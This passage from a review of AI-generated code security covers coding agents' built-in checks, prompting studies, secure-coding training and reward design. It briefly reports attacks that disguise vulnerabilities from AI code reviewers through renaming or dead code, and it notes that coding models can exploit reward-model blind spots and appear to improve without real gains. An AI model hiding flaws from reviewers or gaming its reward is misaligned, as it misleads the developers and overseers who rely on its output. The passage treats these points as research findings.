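*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports overall rates of 75% to 80% in September 2025, up from about 50% a year earlier. But static scanners had already found these flaws, so the test doesn't show whether models can find what scanners miss. The models also reported several weaknesses in a harmless file whose only line wrote a message to an error log.

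Superficial changes can also hide a vulnerability from a model reviewing the code. In their survey, Wu and colleagues describe attacks that rename variables or add unused code while leaving the vulnerability intact. This matters most when an outsider submits code and wants a vulnerability to go unnoticed.

### Checks in current coding agents

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent checks the code it writes with the project's own tests, CodeQL, secret scanning and Copilot code review, and tries to fix any problems before it asks for a human review. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), these checks are free and on by default, though a repository's administrators can switch them off. In June, GitHub extended the security scans to other companies' agents (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

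The agent's composition check covers only new dependencies. GitHub says it looks for malware and for vulnerabilities rated high or critical in severity. In PinTrace, between a quarter and just over a third of the vulnerable releases that models chose had a lower rating, so this check would miss them.

Claude Code has a similar security plugin, but users or administrators have to install it. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes three levels of checks:

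- After each edit, a simple text search looks for risky calls such as `eval(`.
- After each reply, a separate Claude call reviews the changes, up to 30 files at a time.
- When Claude commits or pushes code, another review also reads related files to decide whether a problem is real.

The reviewing model doesn't share a conversation with the one that wrote the code. Developers can also give it rules for their project, such as requiring a permission check before certain pages read from the database. Such a rule could help it find flaws like the one in `show_invoice`. None of the checks block an edit or a commit, and Anthropic warns that the reviewer can miss issues. The company also offers another optional plugin, described in *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, that uses several agents to run a deeper scan.

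The companies' own performance figures are hard to interpret. GitHub says its checks on Copilot's agent prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" between October 2025 and June 2026, but that total doesn't show how many the checks missed. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during testing, which would be true of a fall from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%.

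Independent tests cover only parts of these systems. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities. The reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mainly on style and spelling. GitHub has since had more than a year to improve the tool. The test by Yang and colleagues is more recent, but it used changes to existing software and didn't examine GitHub's full set of default checks.

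GitHub also requires a person to review and merge the cloud agent's work. Human review does not guarantee security either, since the merged pull requests discussed earlier had new scanner findings. Rabbi and colleagues found that when maintainers rejected agents' security-related work, it was often because the work had gone inactive or lacked tests.

### A paragraph of security instructions in 400 applications

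Asking for secure code takes almost no effort and has a measurable effect on new web applications. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 specifications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These included prepared database queries, strong password hashing, access control and secure cookies.

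The same set of scanners then examined all 400 applications:

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity advisories for packages | 198 | 344 |
| Declared packages per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
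| Declared packages per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

After adjustment for tool, complexity and programming language, the paragraph reduced findings by 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%). It also doubled the number of packages, partly because the agents treated the requirements as features to build. In 38 pairs of JavaScript applications that didn't need user accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

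Andročec argues that the extra packages moved the risk instead of increasing it, because the number of advisories per package stayed about the same. But the risk to a user of the application depends on the total number of advisories. A better reason to be less concerned is that many of the advisories were for tools that compile packages during installation, which an attacker may not be able to reach in the running application.

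Naming safer packages in the prompt might remove most of this side effect. Twelve applications used only alternative packages that don't need these tools, and none of them had a high-severity advisory. Andročec noticed the pattern after the experiment and hadn't assigned packages at random, so the idea still needs a proper test.

The 35% drop in findings also may not reflect an equal drop in exploitable flaws, because nobody tried to confirm that the findings were exploitable. About half came from a passive scan of the running website, which reports problems such as missing security headers. A missing header usually makes some other attack easier and may be harmless alone. The paragraph explicitly asked for access control, but the scanners could easily miss a page that shows customers each other's invoices. Andročec checked that the applications started but didn't test all their features,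 so the paragraph's effect on correctness is unknown.

### IOActive's test of prompting levels

IOActive, a company that sells security services, found smaller and less consistent benefits. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) describes six levels of prompting. Level 0 doesn't mention security, and level 1 adds "write secure code". The next three levels name the threat, explain security principles, and show secure and insecure examples. At level 5, the model reviews and fixes its own output.

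The report's summary says that security prompting improved Anthropic's models by 5.4 to 6.8 percentage points and OpenAI's by 0.2 to 1.2, while four of five locally run models got worse. Elsewhere, the report gives OpenAI's models a gain of 3.5 points at level 4 and 0.6 at level 5. It also gives two averages for its main test, 58.9% and 58.1%. Because of these inconsistencies, small differences in the report deserve little weight.

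The scoring is also open to doubt because IOActive used automated static detectors and didn't attack the programs or test whether they worked. StarCoder2, a small model from 2024, ranked fourth out of 27 systems, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because a weaker model writes simpler code with fewer patterns for the detectors to flag. The largest difference between related entries came from the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% by itself and 78.7% in the Codex app.

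IOActive measured the change in a security score and Andročec measured the reduction in the number of findings, so their results aren't directly comparable, although IOActive's gains look much smaller. Andročec's agents also built complete applications, where one instruction can switch on many protective settings at once.

### Prompts and training under real attacks

The most useful comparison counts only programs that work and withstand an exploit. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, tested several methods this way on CWEval, a set of short tasks, and on BaxBench's complete web backends:

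| Model and method | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| With a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| With self-criticism and revision | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| In the Codex harness | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
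| With SafeCoder training | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| With PurpCodeRL training | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |

The reminder helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with little loss of functionality. Self-criticism made nearly all its working CWEval programs secure, but it broke so many programs that the overall result was worse. In one case, the model replaced the encryption mode the task required with a more modern one. This was a reasonable security choice, but the software that had to decrypt the data could no longer read it.

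The Codex harness improved both function and security. That fits the idea that agents benefit from testing their own work, although the comparison doesn't show which of the harness's features helped.

SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL change the model itself. SafeCoder adds examples of secure and insecure code to ordinary training. It increased the number of Qwen's backends that were both working and secure, but only from about 15 to 33 out of 392, and it didn't help on the short tasks. PurpCodeRL rewards the model for following security rules. On CWEval, it reduced both the share of programs that worked and the share that were both working and secure.

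### Rewards from security tests

A reward for secure code is only as good as the test that decides what is secure. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) defines the reward for a program *y* as

$$R(y)=0.6\,R_{\text{func}}(y)+0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}(y)$$

The first term measures how well the program passes functional tests, and the second starts at 1 and falls when Bandit finds a problem. In a small trial, Bandit found no problems in any program, so the second term was always 1. The reward therefore couldn't distinguish a secure program from an insecure one that Bandit had missed. A program that failed every functional test would still have earned 0.4.

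Other researchers use stronger signals. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trains a separate model to judge vulnerabilities. Its evaluation measure gives less credit to secure code that doesn't work. Such a model can have blind spots too, and the coding model may learn to exploit them.

FALCON instead uses counterexamples, which show concretely how a program fails. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that a model can appear to improve on the signal it is optimizing without doing better on separate tests of function and security. FALCON's feedback did improve results on such tests, both when agents used it to repair code and when researchers used it as a training reward.

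A model can learn to write more secure code without getting worse at programming. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that its training improved both the function and the security of the model's code, including for kinds of weakness that were not in the training data. It tested this partly on SusVibes.

Developers can also improve generated code by giving the model current information. Supplying safe version numbers reduced vulnerable dependencies in PinTrace, and full documentation helped models use changed functions correctly. Some tools look up security rules or safe examples and add them to the prompt. Patir and colleagues caution that researchers usually judge these tools with static analyzers, so the reported gains may partly reflect what the analyzers can detect. Documentation for a database library also doesn't cover an application's own access rules, such as which customers may read an invoice.

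### Finding flaws and avoiding them

Some models now find serious vulnerabilities in mature software, but the evidence suggests that this skill only partly helps them avoid the same mistakes in their own code.

Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions about secure programming rules. All four systems they tested averaged at least 86% on every set of rules, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which wrote secure and working backends only about a third of the time. Across ten models, those with higher scores tended to write more secure code. The rank correlation was 0.71 for short tasks and 0.63 for backends, though the backend result fell just short of statistical significance. General ability could explain both the scores and the security of the code.

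Models can also recognize many of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written and that a logic-checking tool had proved vulnerable. They identified the vulnerability in 70 of them (78.7%), which is close to the rate in the ETH study of copied flaws. This test also could not measure false alarms, because all the programs were vulnerable.

*Broken by Default* suggests that training models to review code doesn't reliably teach them to write it securely. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it didn't vary the training. Reviewing is also easier in some ways. A model reviewing code is asked to look for flaws and has the finished code, while a model writing code has to produce working software and include every necessary protection.

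The newest models write more secure code than older ones, as the SusVibes results show. Their growing skill at finding flaws may have contributed, but the company may also have trained them specifically to write secure code. Public results can't separate these two explanations.

Developers who have a model review its own code in a separate step may get more secure code if they ask for specific criticism. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 64% of programs were secure when GPT-4o named a particular problem and fix in its criticism of its own code, compared with 56% when it gave general advice. But GPT-4o may have given more specific criticism on tasks it was better at, so a fair test would assign the two kinds of criticism at random.
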